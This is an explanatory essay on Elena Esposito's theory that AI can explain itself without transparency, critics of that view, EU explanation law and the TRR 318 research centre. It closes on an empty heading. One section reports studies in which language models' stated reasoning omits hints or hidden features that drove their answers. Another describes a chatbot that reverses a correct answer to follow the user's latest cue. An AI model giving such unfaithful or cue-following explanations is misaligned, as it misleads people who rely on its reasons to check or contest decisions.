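# Elena Esposito's sociology of algorithmic explanation and the TRR 318 research centre

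## Elena Esposito, TRR 318 and communication with algorithms

Elena Esposito is a sociologist at the universities of Bielefeld and Bologna who studies the role of algorithms in communication. Her main claim in the debate on artificial intelligence is that a system may be able to explain its results even if nobody can follow its inner workings. She argues that explaining is a form of communication, and that people have always communicated without knowing one another's thoughts. She made this argument in a 2022 article in the journal *Sociologica*. Critics dispute the claim because an explanation can satisfy its recipient and still misrepresent how the system reached its result. They consider that risk too high when a decision concerns someone's credit, medical treatment or liberty.

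Esposito took degrees at Bologna in sociology (1983) and philosophy (1987), and a doctorate at Bielefeld in 1990, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that interviewed her about responsibility and AI, reports that she studied with the semiotician and novelist Umberto Eco and with Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist who built a general theory of society on the concept of communication. She has been a full professor at Bielefeld since 2016 and at Bologna since 2019, and has headed PREDICT, a European Research Council project on algorithmic prediction.

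### The research centre

Esposito also works in TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. "TRR" stands for Transregio, the DFG's format for centres shared by several universities. The first phase ran from July 2021 to December 2025, and the second began in January 2026. The spokesperson is Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist at Paderborn. In the first phase, 22 project leaders and about 40 other researchers, from computer science to philosophy and sociology, worked on 20 projects, according to the centre's brochure, *Constructing Explainability* (2025). Area A studies the process of explaining between two parties. Area B studies explanation as a social practice in organisations and society, and area C studies how computers can represent and compute explanations. The members criticise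 existing explanation software for taking little account of who is asking, and they treat explaining as joint work between the party that explains and the party that wants to understand.

Within area B, Esposito leads project B01 with Philipp Cimiano, a computer scientist at Bielefeld and the centre's deputy spokesperson. The DFG's register entry for the project, *A dialog-based approach to explaining machine-learning models*, still lists her as a head in 2026. Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, who had led the project with them, left in December 2025. The computer scientists in B01 build a system that answers a user's questions about a model's output, and the sociologists study what people in real organisations need from it. The field of application has shifted over the years. The centre's own page, *Project B01*, describes a doctor asking about a proposed treatment, while the DFG entry gives predictive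 policing, in which police forces use software to forecast crime. Esposito is one of many project heads, and the management team on the centre's home page, *Developing Explanations Together*, includes Cimiano but not her, which matters when assessing her influence.

### Opaque models and explainable AI

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote and can reread. A machine-learning model is produced by a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs fit the data. In a deep neural network, the input passes through many layers of these settings, and the numbers in between need not correspond to anything a person would offer as a reason. Esposito (2024) notes in *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* ("Communication with Incomprehensible Machines") that even the people who built such a model sometimes cannot tell how it reached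 a result. This troubles her more because the results are not always dependable. She cites face recognition that works best on light-skinned faces, and crime forecasts that single out certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods.

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. One approach is to build transparent models, whose inner workings a person can inspect and follow. (Esposito calls this property "interpretability" in the *Sociologica* article.) A bank's scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments is transparent. The alternative is to leave an opaque model as it is and add a separate process that explains the output afterwards. This post-hoc explanation may be a sentence, a chart, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that counted most. Suppose a neural network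 rejects a loan application and a second program shows the applicant that a short credit history weighed most heavily. The network is still opaque, but the applicant now has something to check or dispute. Esposito uses "explainability" to mean a system's capacity to actively make itself understandable to a user by producing explanations.

Esposito writes that explaining deep learning is hopeless if "explanation" means a procedure that lets human observers understand what the machine does and why. Researchers who trace computations inside neural networks would disagree, but her argument needs only the weaker premise that an explanation can help someone who has not followed the computation. Her reasons for believing this come from Luhmann.

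### Luhmann's theory of communication

Most theories of communication go back to the model that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver published in 1949. A sender puts information into a channel, noise corrupts some of it, and a receiver takes out the rest. Communication succeeds if the receiver ends up with at least part of what the sender had in mind. Esposito (2025) observes in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that the word itself suggests this, since it comes from the Latin *communicatio*, a making common. On this model, nobody can communicate with a machine that doesn't understand content, because the two sides have no content in common.

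Luhmann rejected the idea that communication transfers thoughts from one mind to another. He held that thoughts never leave the mind that has them, and that a text prompts readers to have thoughts of their own. People can read Cicero without access to his thoughts, and they can follow a washing machine manual even though several people wrote it and may have disagreed with each other.

Luhmann replaced the transfer with a unit of three selections: information, utterance (*Mitteilung* in German) and understanding. In an example Esposito gave the Fondazione Bassetti, a woman who looks out of the window and sees fine weather has information but has not communicated with anybody. If her daughter tells her the weather is fine, the information is that fact, selected from everything the daughter might have mentioned. The utterance is the daughter's act of mentioning it when she could have kept quiet.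 Understanding takes place when the mother grasps both the news and that her daughter wanted her to have it, and only then has communication occurred.

Luhmann thus defines communication from the receiver's side. *Artificial Communication?* (Esposito 2017) gives the example of a man who waves a fly away and an onlooker who takes the gesture for a goodbye. If the onlooker waves back, communication has occurred, whatever the man intended. In this theory, even a misunderstanding counts as "understanding", as long as further communication can follow from it. Communication still needs people who think. Layers of rock enter communication only when a geologist writes about them and somebody reads the article, and the reader then communicates with the geologist, not with the rock. Luhmann accepted the paradox that communication depends entirely on conscious minds yet contains none of their thoughts.

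The opacity of other minds is therefore the normal condition of communication, not a defect in it. Luhmann described this condition as double contingency, a term he borrowed from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. When two people meet, each could act in different ways, each makes the choice depend on what the other will do, and both know this. In the pure case they would be stuck, like two people at the door of a lift who each wait for the other to go first. Greetings, manners, ranks and habits let them act without knowing what the other is thinking. In a 2026 article, *Answer engines and other communication partners*, Esposito describes the whole history of communication as a history of relations between black boxes that are opaque to each other, and an opaque algorithm is one more of these.

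### Artificial communication

Luhmann's definition of communication does not refer to what the sender thinks, so Esposito thought it could include machines. Her 2017 article grew out of a lecture she gave at Bielefeld as Niklas Luhmann guest professor. In it, she argues that algorithms became useful once their designers stopped trying to copy human thought, just as people learned to fly once they gave up building machines that flap their wings. Programs translate from Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language. On her account, such programs reproduce the ability to take part in communication, which does not require intelligence.

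Esposito uses the term "artificial communication" for communication that involves an algorithm someone has built and programmed to act as a partner. It is artificial because the user communicates with the algorithm and not with the person who made it. A partner has to produce something that the user did not expect but that still answers the user's question. Most devices do not do this. A watch shows its owner the time, but nobody treats the reading as communication, and unpredictable readings would only mean that the watch is broken.

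Esposito traces such surprises to people, since an algorithm only follows instructions. With a robotic toy, they come from the user. The child reads moods and intentions into the toy and sees their own perspective, as in a mirror. A learning algorithm connected to the web reflects other people's perspectives instead, because its outputs rework choices that a great many others have made. Esposito calls this virtual contingency, her term for how an algorithm with no freedom to choose gives users the results of other people's choices.

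Her main example in 2017 is web search. Before Google, librarians, editors and other specialists ordered documents. Google's PageRank method, which dates from 1998, ranks pages by their links alone, regardless of what they are about. A page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it. This definition is circular, but a computer can solve it. In the simplest version, each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, and a page's rank is the sum of the shares it receives. If a web has three pages, and A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, then the only ranks that satisfy this rule and add up to 1 are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A ranks twice as high because C passes its entire rank to A, while A splits its rank between B and C.

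The calculation never processes the meaning of a page. The people who placed the links had read the pages and thought them worth pointing to, and the ranking adds up their judgements. Google later added other signals, such as clicks and reading times, so every search also changes the data used for the next. The user receives a ranking that answers a particular query and that nobody had in mind beforehand. Esposito calls the method parasitic, though not as a criticism, because the program exploits understanding that users have already supplied.

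The description suits some systems better than others. Esposito also discusses AlphaGo, Google's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo started from amateurs' games but refined their rather coarse skills by playing millions of games against itself, so humans contributed much less to its play than they do to a search ranking. She is more interested in how people learned from AlphaGo's output afterwards, even though there was no thought behind it for them to share. Its 37th move in one game struck observers as a move no human would make. Professionals studied it and revised their strategies, and Lee won the fourth game with a move that was just as improbable.

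In her book *Artificial Communication* (2022), Esposito applied the idea to other areas, including online lists, digital profiling and the right to be forgotten. Its central thesis, as the interviewer from the Fondazione Bassetti quoted it to her, is that if machines contribute to social intelligence, it is because we have learned to communicate with them, not because they have learned to think like us.

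### Does a partner need a mind?

A reader of Luhmann may object that this stretches his concept too far. The cases he treated as normal involve two conscious people, each of whom knows that the other could have acted differently. The man with the fly did not mean to say goodbye, but he was at least thinking about something, whereas an algorithm is not thinking at all, and its users generally know this. Without a second mind, there also seems to be no utterance, since nobody wanted the user to have this information. The user seems only to be perceiving an object, as with the watch.

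Esposito's reply begins with Luhmann, who in 1997 called it an open question whether work or play with computers could count as communication, and whether the concept should be changed to admit it. In 1981 he had described his own box of index cards as a communication partner. The cards referred to one another in so many ways that a query could turn up combinations he had never stored. Esposito takes her criterion for communication from this piece, though she admits that Luhmann wrote it partly as a joke, and nobody would take the box for a person. The criterion is that the user faces a contingency that reacts to his or her own. Learning algorithms meet it, even though this contingency originates with other users and not with the machine.

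This shows that Luhmann's theory does not exclude machines, but it is less clear that they can take part in communication as he defines it. Esposito herself concedes that no algorithm can generate contingency independently, and that with algorithms understanding is no longer directed at the meaning of an utterance. If so, one of Luhmann's three components of communication has changed its character. In 2017 she left open whether to widen the concept of communication or look for another, and her title had a question mark. The book's title has none, and in 2025 she wrote, "One communicates with the algorithm."

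Whether to call this "communication" may matter less for a theory of explanation than the dispute suggests. Esposito's theory requires that users can draw usable information from an output without sharing any thoughts with its source, and they can do this whatever the process is called. The word becomes risky when people expect the sincerity of a human partner, or a human partner's readiness to answer for what was said, neither of which Luhmann's definition of communication guarantees even between humans.

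### Language models

Since 2024 Esposito has applied the theory to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Her short book *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* grew out of lectures in Graz in November 2023. She identifies three points at which these models rely on people. People wrote the texts from which the models learned to predict the next word. In the tuning stage, people supply examples of good answers or grade a model's attempts, and further training steers it towards answers that would earn high grades. Users also learn to phrase their requests so that the model can use them. This skill is usually called prompt engineering, but Esposito prefers "prompt rhetoric" because the user works on the communication rather than on the machine.

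She treats the failures of chatbots in the same way. In one of her examples, someone asks a system to book a quiet table, and it books the table and then blocks all other reservations for that hour. The system has followed the instruction literally but not as the user intended, which AI researchers call misalignment. In another example, a user asks a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It answers no, because 97 times 101 is 9797. When the user asks whether it is sure, it apologises and says, correctly, that the number is prime. When the user asks again, it returns to its first answer. Esposito concludes that it has no view and merely follows the latest cue. Her statement that chatbots cannot reply "I don't know" fits the models of 2023 better than their successors.

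In the 2025 article, Esposito also writes that fears of an alien mind following its own desires are groundless, because algorithms have no desires. But in the same article, she imagines a system that is asked to reduce workplace injuries and proposes closing every factory permanently. A system could do harm this way without a will of its own, and Esposito counts alignment among the serious problems.

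Esposito has become more careful about whether algorithms understand. In 2024 and 2025 she stated flatly that they understand nothing of what they process. In 2026 she called the dilemma insoluble for now, since nobody knows what understanding is, and did not rule out that the models have a non-human form of it. The later position serves her better, because her theory was meant to do without intelligence and so should not depend on a judgment about how much of it machines have.

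She has also changed what counts as artificial communication, and Google Search no longer qualifies. In 2017 she treated Google as the symbol of the new form. In 2024 she likened search engines to improved library catalogues, and in 2026 she writes that one communicates "through Google Search, not with Google Search", because the user is in contact with the human authors of the pages it finds. A chatbot composes a reply that has no such author, so the chatbot itself is the partner. This distinction is easier to defend, but it depends on who produced the reply, whereas the 2017 test was whether the system returned something unforeseen in response to the user, which a search ranking could do. PageRank still illustrates how a program can use meaning it does not process, but it is no longer an example of a communication partner.

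If the chatbot is the partner, users can also ask it about the results it produces. Fondazione Bassetti asked Esposito whether people would have to learn to communicate with machines. She answered that they probably would, but that it was just as likely that machines would come to explain themselves better to people. She described XAI as an attempt to give users understandable indications of the factors behind a decision, so that they can criticise it and respond.

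## Esposito's case for explanation without transparency, and its critics

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) argues in six steps that it does not. The article belongs to the 2022 volume of *Sociologica* but came out in March 2023.

1. Much of the XAI literature assumes a trade-off between performance and transparency. The most powerful models are the hardest to follow, so anyone who wants an explanation must apparently settle for a weaker model. Esposito quotes the writer David Weinberger, who said that demanding explanations could force AI to be "artificially stupid". She argues that the dilemma arises only if explaining a system means making it transparent.
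2. Transparency is a passive property, whereas explaining is something a system does for its user. It is enough if the user understands what the algorithm does well enough to work with its results, control them and possibly contest them.
3. People explain themselves without becoming transparent. Someone who asks a colleague why she missed a meeting learns nothing about her neurons, and learns only as much about her thoughts as she chooses to tell. The sociologist Charles Tilly showed that people give different kinds of reasons in different settings, from conventional phrases and stories to legal codes and technical accounts. C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, noted in 1940 that people often put their reasons into words only after they have acted and somebody asks. Following Luhmann, Esposito calls every explanation a reformulation, a new message that restates an earlier one so that the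 recipient can carry on from it.
4. Machines face a double standard. People want algorithms to reveal the process behind a conclusion, but they accept descriptions and rationalisations from each other.
5. Post-hoc methods are the technical counterpart of what people do. They leave the model as it is, so it loses no accuracy. Esposito accepts that the explanation will usually contain different information from what the machine used.
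6. The goal is control. Users ask for clarification, receive answers suited to their skills and interests, and can then explore, verify or contest what the machine has done.

For Esposito, a successful explanation means only that users can make sense of what the machine conveys. They may still use the results badly. She leaves open whether the use does good or harm, which she treats as a matter for what she calls Responsible AI.

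The argument's weak point is the move from the fifth step to the sixth. An explanation can differ from the machine's own process and still be accurate, as a good summary is. But the fifth step doesn't require accuracy, and the sixth seems to, since nobody can verify a decision using a false account of it. Esposito counts an explanation as successful if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or elaborate, but a person can do all of these with a reason that played no part in the decision.

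### Explanations in court

Esposito had already applied the idea to law in *Transparency versus explanation* (2021). Legal practice seems at first to support her, because a judge's written grounds state the legal reasons that justify the decision rather than what went through the judge's mind. An algorithm with a hidden process might be able to do the same.

Another difficulty, she argues, is that legal arguments depend on ambiguity, meaning that they allow more than one reasonable reading. Both sides in a case appeal to the same rules, and a party who contests a judgment usually argues that the judge should have read them differently. Vague but convincing grounds also help courts pass on a decision without the incomplete information behind it, which organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption. In her view, an algorithm does not interpret and can only list formal steps, so an opponent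 may find an error in a step but has no interpretation to challenge. Esposito concludes that the machine has to explain "too much, and too precisely", which may narrow the freedom of interpretation behind the rule of law.

Machine-learning systems produce probabilities, which their designers turn into categories such as "ill" and "healthy" by setting a threshold. In a reply printed with Esposito's article, Federico Cabitza of the University of Milan-Bicocca warned that explanations also persuade, so a clear one can make users more likely to follow the system when it is wrong. He calls this effect the white box paradox. Esposito agreed and answered that explanations should therefore give users clues for judging the results independently.

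Part of the 2021 argument is out of date, because current chatbots can easily write a vague judgment or argue both sides of a case. The worry about excessive precision still applies to explanations that consist of a single number.

### A true answer that hides a complaint

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 28,000 euros a year, and tells her that 31,000 would have sufficed. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. The bank could be using either of two models. Both count one point for every 1,000 euros of income and approve anyone with at least 25 points. The first model deducts 6 points for a missed payment, and the second deducts 6 points for living in certain postcodes. The applicant has missed a payment and lives in one of those postcodes, so on either model she scores 28 − 6 = 22,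 and would score 31 − 6 = 25 with an income of 31,000.

The bank's answer is therefore true whichever model it uses, and it helps her to act, since she can wait for a pay rise or apply with a partner. But it doesn't tell her that without the deduction she would have qualified with 3,000 euros to spare. It also doesn't tell her whether the bank uses payment history or postcodes, so she doesn't know which complaint to make. If the bank uses payment history, she could check whether the record of the missed payment is correct. If it uses postcodes, she may have grounds to complain of discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin.

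The bank has accurately told the applicant how the result changes when income changes, but not which data the model used or how it weighed them. The explanation succeeds by Esposito's criterion because the applicant understands it and can respond.

The best reply on Esposito's behalf is that an explanation is a dialogue, so the applicant can ask another question, such as whether she would have got the loan at a different address. With the first model she would still score 22, but with the second she would score 28 and get the loan. A few questions about outputs can thus expose the postcode rule without anyone inspecting the inside of the model. This reply saves much of the theory, but it works only if the applicant thinks of the right question and the bank reruns the model to answer it. If a separate program writes the answers and aims only to be plausible, asking more questions won't help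 her.

She needs a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what produced the output. This is less than transparency, because she doesn't have to follow the whole computation.

### Should the model be opaque at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would object to the bank's choice of model before its explanation. Both invented models are simple scorecards, and either would settle the matter if the bank showed it to the applicant. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that the trade-off in Esposito's first step often doesn't exist. With tables of meaningful data, such as incomes and payment records, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team's transparent model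 of loan default was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations. Many of them rely on a surrogate model, which is trained to imitate another model that people cannot examine. If the surrogate matches the original in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the rest, and the people affected cannot tell which group they are in. If it always matched, the bank could use the surrogate instead. In later work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr (2022), Rudin suggested that simple models do so well because many data sets allow many different models with nearly equal accuracy, and such a large set is likely to include a simple one.

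Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, likewise counts an explanation as real only if it is faithful to how a system computes its predictions. This is awkward for Esposito, who supports her point about the double standard by citing an earlier article he co-wrote.

In 2021, Esposito replied briefly to Rudin that restricting sensitive decisions to understandable models does not solve the general problem behind the demand for explanations. She cited the philosopher Scott Robbins's dilemma that if people already know which considerations should settle a case, they don't need machine learning. This overlooks that a bank, for example, may know that income and payment history should count but still need data to find out how much. Her stronger point is that users may be unable to understand even these models. A model may be very large, its owner may keep it secret, or the user may lack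 the training to read it.

An applicant rejected by a scorecard therefore still needs an explanation. But an auditor can check that explanation against the scorecard, which isn't possible with an opaque model, so Rudin's argument is more convincing for lending. Esposito's case is stronger for language and images, where no known simple model performs as well as a neural network.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

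The problem takes a new form with language models because they can also explain their own answers. Researchers have tested these self-explanations in several ways, and the results depend on the kind of truth being tested.

Explanations are fairly good guides to outputs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Such an edit gives the same kind of information as the bank's figure of 31,000. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

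Tests that plant a cause and then check whether the explanation mentions it are less reassuring. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a sign of which answer the user preferred, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning text mentioned the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Chen and colleagues, whose method Young followed, had earlier found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025.

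Users often read only the final answer, which left out the hint much more often than the reasoning text did. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers did. The exact rates are uncertain, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) is the closest match to the case of the hidden postcode. It describes a search, in simulated hiring, lending and university admissions, for features of an applicant that change a model's decision but never appear in its stated reasoning. The search found such features in the hiring tests.

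In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested the reasons that small open models gave for rejecting options. When a model's stated reason was that an option's profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi inserted a sentence stating one and asked again. In one of three sets of runs, this changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence in the same place did (odds ratio 3.57). The other two sets showed no reliable difference on that comparison. In about 32 per cent of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

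These studies show that a model's fluent explanation is weak evidence of what influenced its answer, but they don't establish a single rate of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test relies on a substitute measure, and the measures can disagree.

Esposito could reply that people also misreport their reasons, so her critics are again applying a double standard. But this comparison leaves out the institutions that hold people to the reasons they give. A judge's private motives may differ from the written grounds, but a higher court can review those grounds and overturn the judgment if they are bad. A model's explanation does not bind the model in this way. The reason given to one applicant may have no effect on the next decision, even when it applies equally.

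Esposito could adopt the position of Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues without giving up much of her own. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), they treat self-explanations as "communicative interfaces" and want to judge them by whether they help people make decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They propose having a language model put the findings of a more faithful technical method into plain words, then checking the wording against those findings. This keeps Esposito's idea of reformulation but adds a way to tell whether a reformulation is accurate.

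### Living with opacity

Weinberger, whose remark about artificial stupidity Esposito quoted, questions the demand for explanations itself. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), from the same issue of *Sociologica*, he connects this demand with a western desire to master the world. Many everyday events, such as a restaurant running out of one dish, have causes too tangled to trace, but machine learning can find useful patterns in them. If a model works and nobody can say how, he suggests, the reason may be that the world is the black box. On this view, Esposito concedes too much because she gives up transparency but keeps control as the goal. In her introduction to the issue, *Explaining Machines* (2023), Esposito asks whether inexplicability is a failure or an opportunity and leaves the question open.

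Weinberger's plea is milder than its title suggests. He supports research on interpretability, calls it a powerful weapon against bias, and notes that counterfactual tests can confirm some biases without revealing their source. He also says that an explanation has to be accurate enough for the task that prompted it, which is a better standard than Esposito's. The figure of 31,000 euros is accurate enough for planning but not for a complaint. An important difference between a refused loan and a missing dish is that the bank chose its model and could choose another.

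Bernard Keenan, a legal scholar, and Kacper Sokol, a computer scientist, start from Luhmann and from Esposito's book but reach more cautious conclusions. In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), they insist that technology does not communicate. A program can select information and present it as a chart or a sentence, but it only simulates communication because it cannot understand. They also consider organisations and social systems such as medicine and law, as well as the individual user. A doctor normally accepts a blood test without questioning how the machine produced it, because the manufacturer, the certifying body and the technician have taken over the risk of error. Tailoring an explanation to one doctor, they argue, does not replace these arrangements.

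Keenan and Sokol warn that post-hoc methods often cannot guarantee correct explanations. Citing Rudin, they allow for prohibition where a decision is legally or politically acceptable only if people understand it. Esposito cites their paper when she sets responsible use aside. The disagreement suggests that Luhmann's theory can describe how people cope with opacity but does not determine when they should accept it.

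### Explanation in European law

Esposito found support for her view in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest fully automated decisions, but under official guidelines from 2017, companies need not disclose the full algorithm. Esposito also cited the European Commission's September 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have let courts, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and the output of its AI system. She read this as abandoning transparency and, in practice, requiring convincing explanations. That reading was generous, because the presumption concerned proof in claims for damages, and the proposal would also have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

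In the same month, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month based on an automated credit assessment. Like Esposito, the Court held that providing a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, is not an adequate explanation. It suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, as the bank does in the loan example.

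But the Court also required companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data the system used. A bank that mentioned income but omitted the postcode would probably fail this test, and so would a post-hoc account built on information the model never used. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling thus supports explanation without full transparency for the customer, but only if the explanation describes how the decision was actually made.

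Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human takes the final decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article would apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the article's scope depends. Article 86 does not require anyone to show the person affected how the model works internally. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a loan applicant would put her questions to the bank rather than to its algorithm.

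## The centre's view of explanation as a social practice, and Esposito's part in it

Esposito judges an explanation by what its recipient can do next, but she says little about how the two parties reach that point. TRR 318 mainly studies this process. In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) describe explaining as joint work in which explainer and explainee settle what needs explaining and what kind of understanding is enough. The paper appeared online about half a year before the centre opened and in print in September 2021. Its twenty authors are mostly computer scientists, linguists and psychologists, and Esposito is the only one of them who lists a sociology faculty as her affiliation.

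### Three faults in explainable AI

The paper's example is a person looking for a new job. A deep-learning program compares her with similar clients and recommends a very unusual combination of further training. Rohlfing and colleagues find three faults in the way XAI research would treat her.

Researchers often consider an explanation complete once it accurately describes how the system works internally. They assume that the thing to be explained exists before anyone asks about it, and that anyone given the information will understand it and know what to do. On these assumptions, the explanation doesn't depend on who asks, so the job-seeker would get the same one as an engineer.

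Some researchers adapt explanations to the user, but they usually collect facts about her beforehand, such as her expertise, personality and role. These facts stay the same while her understanding changes. After hearing something about health services, for example, she may follow more of the explanation and have different questions.

XAI researchers also tend to fix the explanandum in advance, as a scientist does when explaining a particular phenomenon, but in everyday talk it is a "moving target". The job-seeker may want reasons she can challenge, or she may accept the recommendation and want to know what to do next. She may not know which she wants until the conversation is under way.

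### Monitoring and scaffolding

Rohlfing and colleagues propose co-construction as an alternative, which depends on two activities. One is monitoring, which means watching the partner for signs of understanding, such as a question, a nod or a puzzled look, and comparing them with what one expected. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Clark and Krych (2004) in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. They add that researchers still have to verify such findings for explanatory dialogue.

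Scaffolding is a term from research on how adults teach children. Wood, Bruner and Ross used it in 1976 for help that lets a child complete a task the child could not complete alone. The adult adjusts the help to the child's performance and withdraws it as the child improves. Rohlfing and colleagues extend the idea to explanations between adults, in which either person can scaffold the other. The job-seeker can scaffold the explainer, for instance, by saying which part of the recommendation surprised her.

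Real explanations only partly fit this picture. In the 2025 brochure of TRR 318, Rohlfing reports that most of the everyday explanations her team studied began with a monologue, but the explainee usually took an active part by asking questions or looking puzzled. In a children's hospital, the centre's linguists found that doctors' monologues dominated and that patients or their carers started most of the dialogue. Co-construction is therefore partly a description of how people explain and partly a standard the centre wants explainers to meet. A job-seeker dealing with a public office may be more like the patient than like a friend learning a game.

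### The formal model

Rohlfing and colleagues also express the conversation in symbols. In slightly simplified notation, C(t) is the explainee's conception of the explanandum at time t. The explainer cannot see C(t), so they form a model of it, M(t), from the explainee's signals. The explainer's goal, G(t), is what the explainee should come to understand. The explainer estimates the difference between the goal and the model, Δ(G(t), M(t)), and uses it to choose what help to give next. C, M and G all depend on time because the goal can change as well as the understanding.

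Suppose the program's goal is for the job-seeker to understand that it recommended a course in health administration because people with similar records had found work that way. She replies, "So there's a shortage of nurses here?" The program infers that she wrongly thinks a local shortage was the reason. M(t) now differs from G(t), so the program corrects her and mentions the similar clients again. She then asks whether she could keep her present job during the course. The program's goal changes because she now wants practical guidance instead of reasons.

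The model is a sketch and not yet an algorithm. No one can calculate Δ, and the paper lists how to compute it among six open research questions, along with how to recognise signals of understanding and how to revise the goal. The symbols also describe only the explainer's side, although the paper stresses that both parties monitor and scaffold.

The model would not detect two kinds of failure. First, if the job-seeker nods out of politeness, M(t) may match G(t) while C(t) is still wrong. Better monitoring makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Second, the program may give a false account of its recommendation. The model does not compare that account with the computation that produced the recommendation, so Δ can shrink to zero while both parties agree on a false reason. Esposito's theory has the same gap, so both need a separate test of faithfulness.

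### Roles and institutions

People bring expectations to a conversation that they did not create in it. Rohlfing and colleagues deal with these through the concept of a social practice, an established but flexible pattern of joint action towards a goal. Someone who asks for an explanation already knows roughly how explanations go. The linguist Miriam Morek, who compared children's explanations in families and in classrooms, divided the pattern into five "jobs":

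1. The partners establish that the topic is relevant.
2. They settle what needs explaining.
3. They set out the procedures, concepts or causes involved.
4. They close the explanation.
5. They move on to other talk.

Tim Miller, whose 2019 review introduced many XAI researchers to the social sciences, described explaining as a transfer of knowledge. Rohlfing and colleagues place this transfer in the third job. A program that prints its reasons beside a recommendation skips the first two jobs, and the user cannot say what she wanted to know.

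A practice also assigns roles. In the example, the job-seeker asks, the program answers, and the program is treated as the more knowledgeable party. This affects what she dares to question and how she interprets the reply. According to the centre's funding proposal, quoted on the INF Wiki's *Social practice* page, a practice also determines the power structures in a situation, and every explanation re-establishes the practice or changes what people expect of it. If an office answers objections with reasons, its clients will probably expect reasons next time.

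Power makes the problem of the polite nod worse, because a client who depends on the office has more reason to pretend she understands. But the formal model does not include roles or power. Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later research.

### Agreement and disagreement with Esposito

Much of the framework fits Esposito's theory. Both start from the fact that nobody can look into a partner's mind, and both deny that having information is enough to understand something. Rohlfing and colleagues write that more information is not always better. In the framework's example, a driver needs to know only those workings of a car that matter for driving it. Esposito makes the same point by quoting the media scholar Taina Bucher, who warns that too much information "may blind us".

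The two accounts differ on what the partners share. The framework uses the concept of common ground, the mutual understanding that people build up as they talk, and assumes that explainer and explainee pursue a joint goal. In Luhmann's theory, people cannot share thoughts, and communication can continue even when they want different things. Rohlfing and colleagues take a position somewhere in between. They do not reject the idea of transfer altogether, but they cite research in which partners complement each other rather than copy each other's ideas, a view Luhmann could have accepted.

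This difference matters in practice when someone misunderstands. Suppose the job-seeker still believes that the office needs nurses and asks sensible questions about nursing. She can respond and elaborate, so the explanation meets Esposito's criterion of success. An explainer who follows the framework would notice the gap between her understanding and the goal and correct her. The framework handles this case better, but it does so by giving the explainer more authority over what counts as understanding.

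On transparency, Esposito's article in *Sociologica* contradicts the paper she co-wrote with Rohlfing and others. That paper quotes a 2018 survey by Leilani Gilpin and others, according to which explainable models "are interpretable by default", while interpretable models are not always explainable. Esposito argues in the article that a model can be explainable and remain opaque, which conflicts with the first half of that statement. She may have changed her mind in the two years between the papers, or she may have accepted a sentence she disagreed with in a paper that had nineteen other authors.

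The centre also keeps transparency as a goal. The framework proposes to define it from the point of view of the people who demand it, so that it increases their autonomy. TRR 318's brochure says the centre's research aims to make AI "more transparent and accessible", whereas Esposito's argument requires only that AI be accessible.

### The centre's later work

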